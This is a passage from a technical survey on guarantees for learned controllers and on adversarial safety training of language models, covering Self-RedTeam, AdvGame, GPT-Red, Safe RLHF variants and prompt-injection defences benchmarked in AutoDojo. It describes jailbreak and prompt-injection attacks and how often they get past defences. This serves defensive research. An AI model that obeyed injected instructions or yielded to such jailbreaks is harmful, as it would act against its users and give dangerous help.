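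The theorem doesn't limit how long the policy can take to reach the goal. In a task where a robot collects treasure, the critic's upper limit is 50 and ν is 0.05. If the critic's estimate for the starting state were −50, the benchmark could rise up to 2,000 times, but an episode lasts only 1,000 steps. Another theorem bounds that time, but it assumes a known rate at which the fallback approaches the goal.

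The table shows results for swinging a pendulum upright within 200 steps, with 100 trials per entry. The "guarded" setting is meant to use the trained policy for at least 10 percent of steps, and the "high" setting for at least 70 percent.

| Controller | Strong policy: return | Strong policy: goal reached | Weak policy: return | Weak policy: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | −373 | 100% | −373 | 100% |
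| Trained policy alone | −341 | 77% | −1,096 | 0% |
| Wrapper, guarded | −203 | 100% | −376 | 100% |
| Wrapper, high | −274 | 92% | −889 | 12% |

With the strong policy, the guarded wrapper always reached the goal and earned more reward than either of its parts. The same theorem covers the high setting, but with the weak policy at that setting, the wrapper reached the goal before time ran out in only 12 percent of trials. CALF-Wrapper does not prevent collisions or other violations on the way to the goal.

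### Bounds from recorded runs

Conformal prediction gives a probabilistic bound without analysing the policy or its environment. The developer runs the policy repeatedly and gives each run a score, such as the largest error in a robot's predicted path. After 99 runs, the score of a new run has at least a 95 percent probability of being at or below the 95th smallest recorded score, because the new run is equally likely, leaving aside ties, to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking.

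If a planner keeps the predicted path farther than that score from every obstacle, the robot will avoid a collision with at least 95 percent probability. The score must cover the whole run, because a separate 95 percent bound for each of 1,000 steps would allow an error somewhere in almost every run.

The 95 percent figure averages over the recorded runs as well as the new one, so an unlucky set of recordings can give a bound that fails more than 5 percent of the time. As with held-out tests of cost limits, the new run must also come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. An opponent who reacts to the robot would break this assumption. The planner could also break it if the extra distance makes the robot take different routes than in the recorded runs.

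### When the model is wrong

Reachability and the three kinds of certificate rely on a model of the environment. CALF-Wrapper needs no model while it runs, but the proof that its fallback works may depend on one. Marzari and colleagues note that most verification methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, whereas real systems face disturbances and change over time.

In one benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), verifiers must prove that a neural controller stabilises a quadrotor. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small network trained to approximate them, so the verifier has to handle only ReLUs. A successful proof therefore applies to an approximation of the equations, which themselves simplify the behaviour of a real aircraft.

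Small errors in a model can invalidate a guarantee that covers all future time. Suppose the turning system stays at a constant distance from the origin in the model, but the real system moves 1 percent farther away at each step. A state that starts at a corner of the square, 1.41 from the origin, reaches the unsafe distance of 2 after 35 steps.

A certificate with some slack can tolerate a limited error. According to the 2026 tutorial on alpha-beta-CROWN, if V shrinks by a fraction κ at each step and a disturbance adds at most d to V, the system stays in the region where V ≤ ρ as long as d/κ ≤ ρ. The disturbed system must also stay within the box of states that the verifier checked. In the version of the turning system that moves 10 percent closer to the origin at each step, κ is 0.1. If that system starts within the safe distance of 2, a model error of less than 0.2 per step can't push it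 out, because 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 = 2.

The designer then has to show that the model's error stays below the limit. Conformal prediction can help if the score is the largest one-step difference between the model and the real system during a run. The certificate then becomes probabilistic and applies only to conditions like those in the recorded runs.

The experiments above are weak evidence about real machines. For the controllers in the table of verified systems, the proofs and the sampled trajectories used the same equations of motion, so neither tested whether those equations were accurate. Alavi and colleagues query a simulator instead of using equations, but an error in the simulator would carry over to the certificate. Malaniya and colleagues tested their wrapper in four simulators and added noise to the critic's estimates, but this noise does not show how the wrapper handles errors in the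 dynamics. RARL's policies did better than ordinary ones when the robot's mass or friction changed, but they had no certificates.

### Memory, long horizons and opponents

For a policy with memory, a verifier must consider every memory state that a real history could produce, and Marzari and colleagues describe no efficient way to identify these states. A simple enclosure of them also includes memory states that can never occur, so the verifier may report false counterexamples or give a bound too weak to use.

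Transformers present a similar problem because they act on a history whose length can vary. Tools such as alpha-beta-CROWN can represent a transformer and bound its attention layers for one decision, but the bounds may not be tight enough for a long run.

Reachability analysis is difficult over long horizons because the sets it computes grow. Barrier and Lyapunov functions avoid that growth, but their conditions have to hold throughout a region, and the computation needed to check the region rises steeply with the number of state variables. Rare failures are also difficult to assess, because worst-case methods may exaggerate their importance and sampling may never produce one.

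The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of learned agents. Checking each agent separately takes less computation but can miss failures that arise only when the agents interact.

A verifier can treat a strategic opponent as a disturbance and require the certificate to hold for every legal move. This is feasible when a few numbers describe the opponent's options, as with a limited push on a robot. In Go, a certificate would have to cover far too many positions to check one by one. KataGo's own estimate of its chance of losing fails as a supermartingale, because the cyclic attack can raise it from below 1 percent to near certainty within a few moves. A correct estimate would qualify, since it would not rise on average whatever the opponent did.

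## Does adversarial training make language models safe in the worst case?

A language model is also a policy, one that observes a prompt and whose actions are the tokens (words or word fragments) of its response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible 40-token prompts, more than the number of possible states in Go, so nobody can check the response to each one. Developers instead train models against attacks and measure how often attacks still succeed. This training has made known kinds of attack much less successful, but it has not produced a bound that holds for every prompt.

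### Safety training as a game

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with a harmful request it should refuse. Ordinary safety training uses a fixed collection of such prompts. In adversarial training, an attacker model keeps writing new ones while a defender model learns to answer safely and usefully.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, treat this as a zero-sum game. The attacker π_A writes a prompt x, the defender π_D writes a response y, and a reward model (a network that judges responses) gives the defender a score r(x, y). An unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. The problem is

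min over π_A of [ max over π_D of E[r(x, y)] ].

Liu and colleagues prove that if the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every prompt is safe.

1. Suppose the defender's response to some prompt x₀ is unsafe.
2. An attacker that always sent x₀ would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium score is also −1.
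3. A defender that refused every prompt would score at least 0, because the proof assumes that a refusal is safe but unhelpful and scores zero.
4. The defender could therefore gain by switching to refusal, so the two policies were not an equilibrium.

The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It also defines "safe" as whatever the reward model accepts, so it does not rule out harmful responses that the reward model mistakenly accepts.

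The proof treats the response to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually sample their responses. For sampled responses, the proof shows only that the defender's average score on each prompt is at least zero. A defender could meet that condition on some prompt by giving a harmful response half the time and a perfect one the other half.

The paper's training also adds rules to the basic game. The attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse them. Liu and colleagues argue that the theorem applies unchanged with these rules. But the proof uses an attacker that always sends the same harmful prompt and a defender that refuses everything. The rules exclude both policies, so the proof would need different ones.

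### Self-RedTeam

In Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, one network plays both attacker and defender. Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmful and half are benign. The attacker rewrites some of them without changing their intent, the defender answers, and a separate model judges the result. The benign requests prevent the defender from winning by refusing everything.

During training, the share of harmless responses settled near 100 percent, but the results on other prompts were much worse. The attack success rate against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell from 86.4 to 48.9 percent on adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, the dataset that also supplied the starting requests. An attack over several turns of conversation still succeeded 80 percent of the time, down from 88 percent.

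The changing attacker in self-play helped. WildJailbreak attacks on the 14-billion-parameter version succeeded 37.2 percent of the time after self-play, compared with 50.5 percent after similar training on fixed attacks.

### AdvGame

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that a network able to write harmful attacks can't be a safe defender. Their method, AdvGame, first released in December 2025, therefore trains separate attacker and defender networks.

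AdvGame rewards the attacker for getting the defender to comply with harmful requests and to withhold help on benign ones. The game is not zero-sum, because in a zero-sum version the attacker would win whenever it made the defender produce gibberish, which is too easy a goal to teach the defender much.

The judge picks the better of two responses, because language models make such comparisons more reliably than they assign scores. AdvGame also generates its training examples with a moving average of each network's recent parameters, which makes training more stable. Paulus and colleagues removed these features one at a time and measured attack success on three sets of fixed prompts.

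| Version of AdvGame (Qwen2.5-7B) | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores one response at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker made less difference than the choice of judge or the moving average. Much of AdvGame's advantage therefore comes from better and more stable learning, not from a stronger attacker. But the untrained attacker still rewrote requests, so the comparison doesn't show how the defender would do without an attacker.

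Paulus and colleagues show that their game has a unique equilibrium if each policy is a table with a separate entry for every prompt. A KL penalty also keeps each policy close to a reference model, π_ref. At equilibrium, the defender's probability of giving response y is proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β),

where R is the reward and β, set to 0.1, is the strength of the penalty. Any response that the reference model might give therefore keeps some probability. Suppose the reference model answers a certain jailbreak harmfully 90 percent of the time, and a harmful answer earns 0.5 less reward than a safe one. The equilibrium defender would still answer harmfully about 6 percent of the time.

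The equilibrium defender is also given the original request and whether it was harmful, while the trained network gets only the rewritten prompt. Because a table treats each prompt separately, the best defender in the theory doesn't depend on the attacker, whereas a network does, since the attacker determines which prompts it learns from.

### Results under adaptive attack

Paulus and colleagues then ran three established attacks that adapt to the model under test. PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts, while GCG produces unreadable strings and needs access to the model's parameters. The last column gives results for AdvGame's own attacker, which had ten attempts at each request.

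| Model | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama, original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama, AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |

On Qwen, AdvGame cut PAIR's success rate by more than four-fifths, while Self-RedTeam cut it by less than a fifth. Under GCG, the two defences differed by only 1.9 points, or six of the roughly 320 test requests, which could easily be due to chance. AdvGame trained only on readable attacks, and its lead did not carry over to GCG's unreadable ones, though it still cut GCG's success rate by more than half.

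A success rate of 7.2 percent is an average over requests, but an attacker can choose the request and the method. For Qwen with AdvGame, at least one of the four attacks succeeded on between 25.3 percent of requests (if GCG's successes included all the others) and 53.8 percent (if no two attacks succeeded on the same request). In the zero-sum game, a single prompt that reliably produces a harmful response lowers the defender's worst-case score to −1.

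These rates are also lower bounds on what a better attack could achieve. None of the four tests involved training a new attacker against the finished defender, the step that exposed new weaknesses in KataGo. Some old attacks also still worked. The fixed DAN prompts succeeded 42.0 percent of the time against Llama with AdvGame, compared with 32.3 percent for Self-RedTeam. AdvGame also lowered Llama's compliance rate from 98.8 to 69.9 percent on benign WildJailbreak prompts phrased to look harmful.

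### A larger attacker at OpenAI

OpenAI has used attacker–defender training on its commercial models, mainly to protect them against prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks, so they trained it against many defenders.

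OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. The model resisted between just over 50 and 89 percent of attempts when tested with strong attacks, datasets and types of task left out of that training. GPT-Red itself succeeded in less than 4 percent of its attacks on the model in scenarios from a 2025 public competition. That test did not include the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, which would make real attacks harder.

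However, GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test, just as retrained adversaries were a harder test for KataGo. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

### Limits on average harm

Other researchers train language models under a cost limit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then trains the language model to earn high reward. In 2023, Dai and others introduced Safe RLHF, which adds a separate cost model for harm and solves

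maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0.

The limit applies to the average cost over prompts and responses. Costs here can be negative, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones. If 95 percent of responses have a cost of −1 and 5 percent have a cost of 15, the average is −0.2 and the model meets the limit.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces HC-RLHF, which adds a Seldonian test of whether the model's average cost on held-out prompts is below a threshold. When the test required 90 percent confidence, none of the 30 models HC-RLHF produced exceeded the threshold. Zero failures in 30 models shows with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 9.5 percent, just under the 10 percent the method allows.

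The threshold in HC-RLHF has no fixed meaning. Safe RLHF trains its cost model with extra terms that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. HC-RLHF omits these terms and learns only from comparisons between responses, which determine differences in cost but not absolute values. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well but could turn a pass into a failure.

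*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model would have a lower cost at every percentile. But the quantity used in training adds up the improvements and ignores any percentiles where the new model is worse. A model that improved by 2 across the lowest 99 percent of costs would score 1.98, however bad its worst 1 percent became. The method can give high-cost percentiles more weight, which makes such a failure less likely but does not rule it out.

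These limits do not extend to new kinds of prompt. HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and its developers warn that harmful prompts may become more common or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which replaces the adjustable Lagrange multiplier with a fixed penalty, acknowledges that its models may not stay safe as jailbreaks evolve. The 2026 method produced more harmless responses than Safe RLHF on HarmBench requests unlike those in training, but this measured improvement does not establish a limit for such requests.

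Some methods address the risk of rare bad responses to a single prompt. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that applies CVaR to the responses sampled for each prompt. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute statistical bounds on the probability that a model responds harmfully to a given prompt. Their lower bounds can reveal a risk too small for ordinary sampling to detect. Neither approach covers an attacker who switches to another prompt.

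### Restricting what an agent can do

A developer can also limit the damage a deceived model can cause. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection, first with a fixed attack and then with one that adapts to the defence. The adaptive attacker saw only whether its attempts succeeded and revised each attack just six times. The table gives attack success rates against agents using GPT-4o-mini.

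| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters incoming text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters incoming text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard never failed against the fixed attack but failed more than a quarter of the time against the adaptive one. The defences that restricted actions or the flow of data worked best. Progent, which limits an agent to actions that fit the user's request, allowed 7.7 percent of adaptive attacks. CaMeL, which prevents untrusted data from triggering consequential actions, was the most effective overall.

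Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise hotel reviews, and one review contains an instruction to send money. A filter has to recognise the instruction, which an attacker can keep rewording. If the agent is only permitted to read reviews during this task, no wording can make it send a payment. As with a shield on a robot, this protection doesn't depend on the learned policy, but it does depend on correct rules. DRIFT also relies on a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task, and an attacker can try to fool that model.

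These restrictions can make agents less useful. DRIFT lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed by Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.2 to 45.6 percent, and CaMeL caused the largest drop of any defence on four of the five models tested. Progent and ROPE, which tracks where data came from, lowered the share by at most 7 percentage points. Some members of Ma and colleagues' team also developed ROPE, so an independent test of it would be useful.

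Attacks succeeded more often when the user left decisions to outside material, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. On such tasks, the adaptive attack succeeded against PIGuard 54.2 percent of the time, compared with 17.3 percent when the user specified the whole task. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the success rate at or below 11 percent for every type of task, partly because they often limited the agent to reading when the user had not named an action.

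The same approach offers little protection against jailbreaks. When a user asks for dangerous instructions, the harmful output is the text itself, which a model without tools can still write.
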